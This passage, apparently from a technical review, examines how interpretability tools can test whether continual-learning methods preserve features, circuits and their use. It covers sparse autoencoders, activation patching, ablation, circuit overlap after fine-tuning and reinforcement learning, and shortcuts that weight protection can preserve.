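Here $a_i$ is how strongly image $i$ activates the feature, and $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of images $i$ and $j$, which are vectors produced by an encoder network. If two images with activations of 1 have a similarity of 0.9, and a third with an activation of 0.1 has a similarity of 0.2 to each, the score is 0.78, because the third image activates the feature too weakly to affect the score much.

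Filus and colleagues computed this score for one configuration, Learning without Forgetting (LwF) on two Tiny ImageNet tasks. Active features scored well above a baseline that shuffled the embeddings among the images. But the embeddings came from the same network that supplied the SAE's inputs, which raises the score of any feature. Suppose activations are spread evenly over 20 directions. Images three standard deviations out along a random one of these directions would have an average similarity of about $9/(9+19) = 0.32$, while random pairs would average zero. An arbitrary direction would therefore also beat the shuffled baseline. Using embeddings from a separately trained network, or comparing the features with random directions, would make the test stricter.

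### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap and colleagues tested whether SAEs find readable features in language models that have learned nothing. They used models from the Pythia family with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of them:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- a copy with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
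- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept (the vectors that represent each token at the input);
- a control in which each token receives a fresh random vector every time it occurs.

The researchers trained each SAE on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. They used Llama 3.1 70B to write the labels and perform the fuzzing test. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results for the two model sizes retested.

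The scores also barely changed with the quality of the SAE. On the one-billion-parameter model, an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active features at a time reconstructed the activations much less accurately, but its labels scored about the same.

Examples from the randomised models suggest that these readable features track a word regardless of its meaning. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature had "trainers" as the active word in all its top examples, which were about tennis-club staff, medical simulators and Asics shoes. Its label began with people who train others. In a fully randomised copy, another feature responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and its label described people or entities with authority over something. A random network can support such features because the same token always enters as the same vector,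 and random layers preserve much of that regularity.

To measure this, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top examples. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy $H$ of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. In the randomised models, features that responded to more tokens also had labels that predicted their activations less well. Only the trained model had features that responded to many tokens and still had accurate labels. Entropy alone doesn't measure meaning, since the random-vector control had high entropy and useless labels.

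For continual learning, this means that a frozen, untrained network could have many readable features and keep all of them. The same may be largely true for images. An untrained classifier probably gives similar activations to pictures with similar colours and textures, so an SAE might find a feature like "brown and furry".

### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the network and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov and colleagues kept a trained network and randomised parts of the SAE. This tests whether training the SAE finds anything that a partly random SAE would miss.

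An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature activates, and a decoder, which stores the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues froze one or the other at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the starting directions at 0.8 or above. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B, a language model, averaged over three seeds, with 73,728 candidate features of which about 160 are active at a time:

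| SAE | When features activate | Directions | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | Learned | Learned | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Learned | Near random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | Learned | Random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | Random, with a learned threshold | Learned | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

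Explained variance is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average. The probing column shows how well the single most relevant feature predicts a concept such as sentiment, where guessing gives 0.5. For causal editing, the researchers transfer feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and check whether the model places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

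Korznikov and colleagues show that an SAE can score surprisingly well on their measures with much of it held at or near random values. But their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong. Their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each measure, so no single baseline has all the quoted scores. In their significance tests, full training also does better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

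The label scores also need careful interpretation. In a single run, labels for the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. But a label describes when a feature activates, and the soft-frozen SAE learned that freely. Its directions were also not very random. A vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The frozen encoder is a better test of whether features must be learned to be readable, and only about 30 per cent of its features scored above 0.7. Random activation patterns are therefore sometimes readable, but much less often than learned ones.

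The editing scores for other layers and models are hard to interpret. The measure averages whether the intended fact changed and whether other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one baseline failed to train and had an explained variance of zero, yet it scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE of the same type. This gap is too small for similar scores to be good evidence of whether an SAE works.

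### How far these results count against SAEs

According to a commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others defended SAEs by replying that the random-network results are valid but partly reflect the automated labelling pipeline. This summary is second-hand, but it fits the evidence that entropy distinguished trained networks from random ones where the label scores did not. The commenter was not surprised that SAEs might learn features of the data instead of the model.

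Heap and colleagues also cite earlier studies that found clearer differences between trained and random models. In work from 2023, label scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and in a 2024 study, SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest language is a special case because its concepts already appear sparsely in the text, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. Neither they nor Korznikov and colleagues claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained networks.

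Part of the problem is the measures themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of SAE tests and the source of the probing and editing measures above. Two other measures in the set failed several checks. The rest varied more than expected when rerun on the same SAE and were worse than expected at telling SAEs apart. Because the measures don't distinguish well between good and bad SAEs, a high score or a tie with a random baseline is only weak evidence of whether a feature is meaningful.

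### Agreement between random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues list this sensitivity among the documented problems of SAEs, citing Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*.

Their own synthetic experiment shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well with the wrong features. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions and trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 dictionary entries. BatchTopK, the kind Filus and colleagues used, explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered only three of the true features. TopK, a close relative, recovered 99.9 per cent. When some features were much more common than others, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three kinds recovered 7 to 9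 per cent, almost all among the most common. Filus and colleagues used much smaller dictionaries relative to the layer's size, which makes recovery easier, so these figures may not apply to their experiment.

To measure agreement between two SAEs, a researcher can match each feature in one to the feature with the most similar direction in the other, then check whether the two features activate on the same inputs. Some similarity arises by chance. In a 512-dimensional layer, the best match for a random direction among 1,024 random candidates has a cosine of about 0.14. The chance level will be higher for real activations because they concentrate in fewer directions. Partly random SAEs can provide a better estimate.

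This comparison means little unless the SAEs start from different weights. In one SAE that Korznikov and colleagues followed, most directions had barely moved after 5 per cent of training, although explained variance had already reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86. Two SAEs with the same starting weights may therefore agree partly because neither moved far. The same problem arises when the checkpoint's SAE is trained further on the later network. Its features may keep their old directions because training started there, even if other directions would now fit the network better.

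A feature that appears under only one seed is weak evidence of preservation because it may reflect an arbitrary way of dividing up the activations. Suppose a network encodes penguins and snow in separate directions. One SAE has an entry for each, while another has a single entry for their sum. If later training erases the snow direction, the second SAE will show a "penguins on snow" concept that has partly faded, although the network never had such a concept. If the layer doesn't change, every entry in both SAEs will count as retained, however arbitrary.

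A dictionary of limited size may leave out a rare but real feature, so a feature that fails to recur isn't necessarily arbitrary. Recurrence also doesn't prove that a feature is meaningful. The single-word features of a random network come from the text, so they would probably recur too.

Individual features need to be matched across runs, because averages can stay stable even when the features differ. Filus and colleagues repeated one configuration ten times and found that most of their summary measures varied little, apart from the share of concepts that translation recovered. But two runs could each recover 30 of their own 40 concepts without sharing any.

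### Prototypes visible as image parts

An older approach avoids the problem of interpreting a separate dictionary by building readable parts into the classifier. Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues (2023), in *ICICLE*, adapted a network that classifies by comparing parts of an image with learned prototypes, ten for each class. A prototype is a vector $p$, and the network compares it with the vector $z$ for each position in the image:

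$$\text{sim}(p, z) = \log\frac{\|z - p\| + 1}{\|z - p\| + \eta}$$

The constant $\eta$ is very small, so the similarity is high only when the two vectors are close. The network adds up the highest similarity for each of a class's prototypes to get that class's score. A map of the similarities shows where in the image a prototype responds, such as on a bird's wing. Because these similarities determine the answer directly, the network certainly uses the prototypes, whereas it may not use a given SAE feature.

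Later training can move the response elsewhere, which the researchers call interpretability concept drift. They measured it by intersection over union (IoU), the area that the earlier and later responses share divided by the area that either covers. If each covers ten cells of a grid and they share five, the IoU is 5/15, or 0.33. The table shows results for photographs of 200 bird species in four tasks. The accuracies are from the end of training, with the network told which task each image belongs to:

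| Method | IoU, first task's prototypes | IoU, all earlier prototypes | Accuracy, first task | Accuracy, last task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.115 | 0.151 | 0.7% | 75.9% |
| LwF | 0.221 | 0.188 | 16.9% | 74.3% |
| EWC | 0.192 | 0.334 | 24.4% | 60.2% |
| ICICLE | 0.705 | 0.728 | 52.3% | 72.3% |
| Frozen feature extractor | – | – | 80.6% | 45.5% |

EWC more than doubled the overlap compared with plain fine-tuning, but most of the response still moved. ICICLE did much better, partly because its training penalises changes in similarity at the position where an old prototype responds most, which is nearly what IoU measures. But its higher accuracy on the first task suggests that the prototypes also remained more useful.

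Rymarczyk and colleagues say that freezing preserves prototypes best because the old weights are fixed, but they report no IoU for freezing. The IoU would be 1 by construction, because the same image always gives the same map if the feature extractor and the old prototypes never change.

A perfect IoU doesn't show that the prototypes were right in the first place, because it only compares each map with its own earlier version. A prototype for cardinals that responds to branches will score 1 if it still responds to the same branches, and so will a frozen random prototype. This risk is realistic. When the researchers started new prototypes from image parts unlike any existing prototype, many landed on the background and learned irrelevant patterns, which freezing would have preserved. These patterns also responded to images from other tasks.

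IoU can also mislead when a prototype does change. A prototype that moves from a bird's left wing to its right wing scores 0, although a person would give it the same name. One that stays on the head but switches from colour to shape scores 1. Human-drawn outlines of birds and their parts would help test whether a prototype responds to the right part, and recoloured images would help separate colour from shape.

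### Controls for a claim of semantic preservation

A claim that a network preserved a named feature, such as "penguins", needs a label written before the later training and comparisons that could show the label to be wrong. For SAE features, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Train several SAEs on the checkpoint from different starting weights. Keep the features that recur more closely than chance predicts, in both their directions and the images that activate them.
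2. Label each feature using one set of images and test the label on another. Include images that activate the feature weakly and near misses, such as other black-and-white birds.
3. Repeat the procedure on the network from just before the task and on a copy with random weights of the same scale. On the checkpoint itself, also try an SAE with a random encoder.
4. Mix the features from all these sources, and hide where each came from until the labelling and scoring are finished.
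5. Apply the original labels, unchanged, to the corresponding features in the later network.

Label scores need the same baseline correction as probe scores. For example, the label "penguins" might score 80 per cent on the best-matching feature before the task, 88 per cent at the checkpoint and 85 per cent after later training. In that case, three of the eight points that the task added were lost.

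Researchers should report these scores for each feature, because an average can hide a few abstract features among many that respond to a single word or colour. They should also avoid writing new labels for the later network before running the test. The old and new labels can each fit their own network well while describing different things, and the high scores would then hide the change.

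## Whether the network still uses what it retains

A feature can keep its direction, its label and its probe score without affecting any of the network's answers, so testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

### A feature that a probe reads and the network ignores

Suppose a network learns in task A to tell 7s from 1s. Hidden unit $p$ is 1 if the image has the horizontal bar of a 7 and 0 otherwise, and unit $q$ does the same for the sharp corner where the bar meets the stem. The network computes the score $2p - 1$ and answers "7" if the score is positive. A researcher then freezes the weights into $p$ but not the output weights, and training on task B changes the score to $2q - 1$. Every 7 in the old test set has both a bar and a corner, so accuracy on task A stays perfect. A probe on $p$ still identifies every 7 after task B.

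Ablation removes a component and measures the change in the output. The researcher can set the component to zero, to its average over many inputs (mean ablation), or to its value on another input chosen at random (resample ablation). These are the scores for an image of a 7 with zero ablation:

| Network | Nothing removed | $p$ set to 0 | $q$ set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 1 | −1 | 1 |
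| Final network | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Removing $p$ changes the checkpoint's answer but not the final network's. The frozen unit still carries the information, but the network no longer uses it.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the network on a 7 and records that $p = 1$. They then run it on a 1, where $p = 0$, and set $p$ to the recorded value before the network computes its score. The checkpoint's answer changes to "7". The final network still answers "1", and only patching $q$ changes its answer.

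Circuit analysis applies the same idea to connections. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a network's performance on a task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used a search algorithm called ACDC to find circuits. ACDC starts with every connection and replaces the signal through each one with its value on an altered input. If the output hardly changes, the algorithm deletes the connection. In the final digit network, it would delete the connection from $p$ to the output and keep the one from $q$. The researcher then checks that the remaining connections can produce the right answers alone (sufficiency) and that the network fails without them (necessity).

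### Stored information that patching makes usable

Language models can also store information they fail to use. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on facts from biomedical and academic databases. Qwen-2.5-7B recalled 99.6 per cent of the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12.4 per cent of questions that required chaining two of them, such as naming a drug that targets a gene after learning about the gene and the drug separately.

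The researchers then copied the model's internal state for the question's main entity from one layer to another, and accuracy rose to 50.4 per cent. Copying the state added no outside information, so the model must have held something useful at a layer where its reasoning could not draw on it. This accuracy is an upper bound because the researchers chose the layer that worked best, but the gains were still much larger than those from generic perturbations.

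*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports a similar effect with attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Given one example of an abstract rule, a model answered 17 per cent of questions correctly. Accuracy rose to 88 per cent when the researchers patched certain heads, replacing their activations with those from a prompt with ten examples. The copied activations might have contained the answer itself, so the researchers also patched in activations from a prompt that used the same rule with entirely different words. Similarly, a network that fails an old task after later training could still have most of the circuit for it, and patching can test this.

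### Circuits after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it preserves more of a model's circuits. SFT trains a model to reproduce reference answers, while RL rewards the model for correct answers it writes itself. The researchers used both methods to adapt Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with 576 attention heads, to science questions.

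To find a circuit, they gave each head $h$ a mask value $m_h$ between 0 and 1. It blends the head's activation on a question with its activation on an altered version of the question:

$$\tilde{a}_h = (1 - m_h)\,a_h^{\text{base}} + m_h\,a_h^{\text{source}}$$

Training adjusts the masks to make the altered question's answer more likely, while a penalty keeps the number of swapped heads small. The heads whose masks end up near 1 form the circuit. The researchers ran this search on the original, SFT and RL models.

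Their measure of differential circuit vulnerability then compares the masks. A head counts as vulnerable if

$$m_h^{\text{SFT}} < m_h^{\text{RL}} - \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a chosen margin. With a margin of 0.1, a head with a mask of 0.2 after SFT and 0.9 after RL would be vulnerable. The original model's mask doesn't appear in this definition. A head that was at 0 in the original model, stayed at 0 under SFT and rose to 1 under RL would also count as vulnerable, although SFT took nothing away. The comparisons with the original circuit are therefore better evidence about preservation:

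| Model | Heads in its circuit | Original circuit's heads kept | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 297 | – | – |
| SFT | About 265 | 52% | 46% |
| RL | About 296 | 68% | 51% |

The last column is calculated from the circuit sizes. The SFT circuit covers 46 per cent of all heads, so a random circuit of that size would contain about 46 per cent of the original one. The SFT circuit's overlap with the original exceeds chance by 6 percentage points, and the RL circuit's by 17. RL still leads after this correction, but both circuits resemble the original much less than the raw percentages suggest. The study also doesn't report how much two circuit searches on the same unchanged model would overlap. If they shared only 70 per cent of their heads, the RL result would be close to the best possible.

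In the runs that reached high accuracy on the new task, SFT kept 63.5 per cent of the original heads after one pass through the data and 59.0 per cent after two. RL kept 69.8 and then 72.5 per cent. A separate measure of the circuit's influence on the output was also higher after the second pass, at 10.6 for RL and 6.3 for SFT. But RL's figure had fallen from 15.8 even as its share of heads kept rose, so the number of heads kept doesn't show how strongly they influence the output.

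The researchers describe RL training as starting from the SFT model, although their training curves start both methods at 100 per cent. If RL did start there, the RL model's larger overlap would mean that RL restored part of the circuit, not that it preserved it. The comparison also can't separate the effect of RL from that of additional training.

The choice of questions further limits the claim about forgetting. Rojas Nunez and colleagues searched for circuits on chemistry questions, which belong to the new task. The overlap therefore shows how far each model still answers chemistry questions with the heads the original used. It doesn't show what happened to the circuits for common sense, following instructions or writing code. The researchers list six benchmarks for such abilities and state that RL retained them better, but they give no scores. The study covers one original model, one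 target task and only attention heads, so it supports only the narrow conclusion that the RL model used more of the original heads on chemistry questions. That this explains why the RL model forgot less remains a hypothesis.

Neither SFT nor RL clearly spared or targeted the heads that the original model needed most. The correlation between a head's necessity and its change in mask was −0.125 under SFT, which was not statistically significant, and 0.022 under RL.

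### Circuits during continual pre-training

*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (January 2026), a mechanistic analysis, followed a one-billion-parameter Llama model through ten epochs of further pre-training. After each epoch, the researchers extracted the circuit for recalling facts and compared it with the original, using five runs. The overlap dropped sharply in the first epoch and kept falling. The study concludes that this reorganisation explains why the model learned facts unstably and forgot them.

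The fall in overlap and the performance of each circuit are measurements, but the explanation of forgetting is based on a correlation. Circuit performance rose and fell over the epochs in much the same pattern as the model's factual accuracy. A circuit is part of the model, so the two would probably move together whatever caused the forgetting. A causal test would restore the original circuit's activations in a later model to see whether lost facts return, or freeze the circuit during training to see whether the model forgets less.

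Another of the study's measurements complicates the explanation. The researchers followed three fixed circuits through training: the original, the one from epoch 7, when factual accuracy peaked, and the final one. The original circuit performed best in the last epochs, although newly extracted circuits had been diverging from it since the start. Its connections evidently still worked, even if the search algorithm no longer selected all of them.

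### Patching between the checkpoint and the final network

Cross-model activation patching copies activations between two networks running on the same input. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced it to study how language models track entities in a text. The researchers copied the outputs of selected heads from two fine-tuned models into the base model, Llama-7B. Patching one group of heads was enough to raise the base model's performance to that of the fine-tuned models.

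In continual learning, the two networks are the checkpoint and the final network. The researcher runs both on the same old-task inputs, copies one component's activation from the checkpoint into the final network, and lets the later layers compute an answer. The researcher then patches in the reverse direction. If the final network now fails the old task, the two results together help to locate the damage:

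| Checkpoint into final network | Final network into checkpoint | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Restores the old answer | Breaks the old answer | The component no longer supplies the old signal, but later layers can still use it |
| Has no effect | Leaves the old answer intact | The signal survives, but later layers no longer use it |
| Has no effect | Breaks the old answer | The component and the later layers have both changed |

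Patching an equal number of randomly chosen components shows how much effect any patch of that size would have. Patching the whole layer shows whether the later layers can still solve the task.

Both patches can also fail when neither network has lost anything. If later training reorders a layer's units along with their outgoing weights, both networks still work, but activations patched from one into the other reach the wrong connections. A linear translation, like the one Filus and colleagues fitted, can correct for this before patching. The translation needs the control described earlier, a translation fitted from a network that never learned the task.

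*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that activation patching locates where information takes effect while the network runs. A successful patch therefore doesn't identify which weights produced the signal, and the protected weights may be several layers earlier. Copying groups of weights from the checkpoint into the final network tests their contribution more directly, but it cannot measure the contribution of weights that never changed.

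### Ablating protected and unprotected components

To test whether the old task still depends on what a method protected, a researcher can choose the 20 most strongly protected units and match each with an unprotected unit from the same layer that has a similar average activation. The researcher ablates each group in the checkpoint and again in the final network. These accuracies on task A are invented:

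| Network | Nothing removed | Protected units removed | Unprotected units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 95% | 55% | 90% |
| Final network | 93% | 85% | 60% |

The effect of the protected units fell from 40 points at the checkpoint to 8 at the end, while the effect of the unprotected units grew from 5 points to 33. Accuracy hardly changed, but the old task now depended mostly on unprotected units. If the effects at the end had been about 38 points for the protected units and 5 for the unprotected ones, the results would have supported the claim that the method preserved the network's use of the protected units as well as its accuracy.

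A single unprotected group might be unusual, so the researcher should draw many and compare the protected group with all of them. The change in the correct answer's logit is often a better measure than accuracy, because a network that already does badly on the old task has little accuracy left to lose. For PackNet, much of this is unnecessary because later training can't change the old circuit.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) made this kind of before-and-after comparison on a task that involves completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Ablating groups of heads from the original circuit had a much larger effect after the model was fine-tuned on this task than before. But an old task that receives no further training could easily show the opposite.

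### Abnormal activations and backup components

Ablation can push a network into states it never reaches on real inputs, so a fall in accuracy may reflect general disruption. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced some of this distortion to the step that rescales a model's internal state before it produces an output. Removing an attention head usually makes the state smaller, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains. For one head, on the tokens where it mattered most, this happened 91 per cent of the time with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and always with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head could even raise the logit of the correct word when the head had been supporting that word.

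Resample ablation is a better default than zero ablation because it uses values that the component actually takes, but it can still combine activations that never occur together. In one comparison, Bayat Makou and colleagues found a small difference between circuits that was significant under resample ablation but disappeared under both mean and zero ablation. A claim that the network still uses what it retains is therefore safer if it holds under more than one kind of ablation.

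Backup components create the opposite problem, because ablation can make an important component look useless. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that removing one attention layer of a language model caused another to compensate. Rushing and Nanda measured this self-repair for single heads:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

The direct effect, DE, is what the head itself adds to the logit of the correct word. If the head adds 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, other parts of the model have made up the difference, $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. In their experiments, this repair was usually partial and varied greatly from word to word, sometimes exceeding the original loss. Rescaling accounted for perhaps 30 per cent of the repair.

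If the digit network's score were $2\max(p, q) - 1$, removing either unit would change nothing on the old images, while removing both would turn every 7 into a 1. So if ablating a protected unit has no effect, the network doesn't *need* the unit, but it may still use it. Ablating the unit together with its likely backups helps detect this use, as does measuring the unit's direct effect. The before-and-after comparison needs the same care, because later tasks may add a backup for an old feature. Ablating the feature would then have less effect even though the network still used it.

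### Patching a direction that the network does not use

Researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole unit or layer, because features usually correspond to directions. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how this can make a network appear to use a mechanism that it doesn't. This happens when the chosen direction mixes a *disconnected* part, which varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, with a *dormant* part, which could affect the output but hardly varies.

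Suppose a layer has two coordinates and the output equals the second. Every 7 produces the activation $(1, 0)$ and every 1 produces $(-1, 0)$. The first coordinate is disconnected, and a probe can read the digit from it perfectly. The second is dormant. Now patch from a 7 into a 1 along the diagonal direction $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$(-1, 0) + v\,v^\top(2, 0) = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Patching this direction alone raises the output from 0 to 1, but only by activating a pathway that no real image activates. Patching the whole layer gives $(1, 0)$ and leaves the output at 0, so the rise doesn't show that the network uses this direction to identify the digit.

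*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) also recommends whole-layer patching as the reference. It proves that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the other diagonal direction changes the output by −1, which cancels the 1.

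This matters for methods that search for the direction with the largest effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, on film reviews, intervening along a learned direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B's final internal state moved the output three times as far as replacing the whole state. Most such excesses in their experiments disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of changing the input, instead of training it to maximize the effect.

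An excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because a network may contain real features with opposing effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz also note that Wu and colleagues dispute the dormant-pathway interpretation of one published case. But the excess isn't stronger evidence that the network uses the direction. Researchers who patch an old feature's direction from the checkpoint into the final network should therefore also report the whole-layer effect and check whether the patched activations stay within the range that real inputs produce.

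### When old behaviour runs on a new circuit

A network may keep its old answers but produce them with a different circuit. Before concluding this, a researcher needs to know how much extracted circuits differ when nothing has changed. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five language models for one simple task, copying a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the text, and varied how common the words were. Circuits for common and rare words differed, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with words of the same frequency. Two such circuits shared on average only 39 to 80 per cent of the connections found in either one, depending on the model.

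The differences in structure corresponded to little difference in function. Connections that the search had selected for only one frequency group improved performance on the other groups 81 to 97 per cent as much as on that one. The same procedure could detect a difference, since it found one in small networks trained to use separate components for two rules.

The equivalent test in continual learning is to keep only the checkpoint circuit's connections active in the final network and see whether the network still gives the old answers. Leaving extra connections active can make a poor circuit look good. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection from each selected component, accuracy rose by up to 85 points.

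Suppose ablating the old circuit along with likely backups leaves the old answers intact, while ablating a new circuit destroys them. The network then no longer uses its old circuit, even though the behaviour has survived on the inputs tested.

The new circuit may still compute the same thing with different parts. If later training had copied the bar detector from $p$ into another unit, patching the checkpoint's "bar present" signal into that unit should change the answer as it did in $p$. The two units should also respond the same way to unfamiliar images. If both tests succeed, the network would have preserved the content, but not in the weights that the method protected. To credit the method for this, the researcher would have to show that an unprotected network trained on the same tasks loses the content.

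In the digit network, $q$ detects a corner rather than a bar. A 7 written with a rounded corner gives $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so the checkpoint classifies it as a 7 and the final network classifies it as a 1. The old test set contains no such image, so accuracy on it stays perfect even though the final network can no longer recognise some 7s.

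## When protection preserves shortcuts, backdoors or narrow skills

If a network learned a rule for the old task that its trainers did not want, protection can preserve that rule along with the old weights, the old features and the network's use of them.

### Cows on grass

Suppose task A is to tell cows from camels, and in every training and test image the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The network computes a score $z = w_g\,g + w_s\,s$ and answers "cow" if the score is positive. The background signal $g$ is 1 for grass and −1 for sand. The body-shape signal $s$ is weaker because the animals appear in many poses, so it is 0.2 for a cow and −0.2 for a camel. Both signals predict the label perfectly. Gradient descent from zero increases each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so training might end with $w_g = 3$ and $w_s = 0.6$. A cow on grass then scores 3.12,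 which gives "cow" a probability of 96 per cent.

In this model, the Fisher score of a weight is $p(1-p)\,x_i^2$, where $p$ is that probability and $x_i$ is the signal that the weight multiplies. The background weight scores 0.0405 and the shape weight 0.0016. EWC therefore protects the background weight 25 times as strongly, because changing it would shift the old predictions most.

If the penalty holds both weights in place during task B, accuracy on the old test set stays at 100 per cent and backward transfer (BWT) is zero. A cow on sand scores −2.88, so the network gives it only a 5 per cent probability of being a cow. The network would have given the same probability at the checkpoint, so training on task B caused no forgetting.

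EWC also penalises the obvious correction, which is to set $w_g = 0$ and $w_s = 15.6$. Every old image would then get exactly the same score as before, and the network would also recognise cows on sand. A penalty based on the full Fisher matrix would be zero for this change, because the old predictions stay the same. But EWC treats the weights as independent, so its penalty is $0.36\lambda$.

The example assumes that the accidental cue is easier to learn than the real one. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves something similar for a simple nonlinear model, where the accidental feature competes with the intended one and eventually suppresses it. In deep image classifiers, *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found that shortcuts involve the whole network. Shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the cue, and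 deep layers by losing the intended feature. Protecting only some layers is therefore still likely to protect the shortcut.

### Shortcuts in a sequence of tasks

Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, tested whether continual learning methods carry a shortcut from one task to the next. In one experiment, they showed half of the first task's CIFAR-100 classes almost always in grey and the other half almost always in colour. In the second task, colour was unrelated to the label. They then measured how often changing only an image's colour turned a correct answer on the second task into a wrong one.

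Networks that had learned the biased first task relied more on colour in the second. The effect was mostly larger with continual learning methods than with plain fine-tuning, and it grew as the researchers adjusted each method to favour stability. The effect also depended on the cue. On photographs of faces, where the cue was gender, the bias did not always transfer with plain fine-tuning.

Stability helped when the researchers reversed the order, training on an unbiased task first and a biased one second. The methods that changed the network most let the new bias affect the old task. Protection can therefore protect a sound skill from later shortcuts, as well as preserve a bad skill.

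In *Where is the Truth?*, Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024) built a dataset in which remembering every task is not enough to learn the right rule. Each computer-generated image shows four objects, and the network must classify the image by whether they include both a sphere and a small cube. In the first task, every positive image also contains a blue object, and no negative image does. The same is true of metal objects in the second task and large objects in the third.

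The dataset has two versions. In the "disjoint" version, each cue appears only in its own task, so the rule "blue, metal or large" fits every image. In the "strict" version, one task's cue can turn up in another task's negative images, so this combined rule fails. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 after all three tasks, averaged over five seeds. The clean images follow only the intended rule, and guessing gives 50 per cent:

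| Training | Disjoint, first task | Disjoint, clean images | Strict, first task | Strict, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 50.1% | 47.7% | 49.1% | 50.0% |
| Replay, 100 stored images | 100.0% | 50.1% | 54.6% | 51.0% |
| All earlier images kept | 100.0% | 49.9% | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| All tasks at once | – | 50.0% | – | 95.7% |

On the disjoint version, replay kept perfect accuracy on the first task, but the network did no better than guessing on clean images. Training on all tasks at once also failed, so the shortcut came from the data rather than the order of the tasks. The network could learn the intended rule, since it reached 97 per cent accuracy when trained on clean images.

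The order did matter on the strict version. A network that kept every earlier image ended 23 points below one that trained on all the same images together. Busch and colleagues attribute this gap to the shortcuts learned first. The intended rule might also have been harder to learn starting from any network that was already trained, and a sequence that began with clean images would test this. A second model, which lists the objects' properties before it answers, scored 69.9 per cent with sequential training and 70.8 per cent with joint training, so how much sequential training lowers the score also depends on the architecture.

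EWC forgot the first task in both versions, so this experiment shows a shortcut surviving under replay but not under weight protection. Replay can preserve shortcuts without protecting weights, because the stored examples contain the same cues as the original data.

### A robot that remembers its tasks only in familiar scenes

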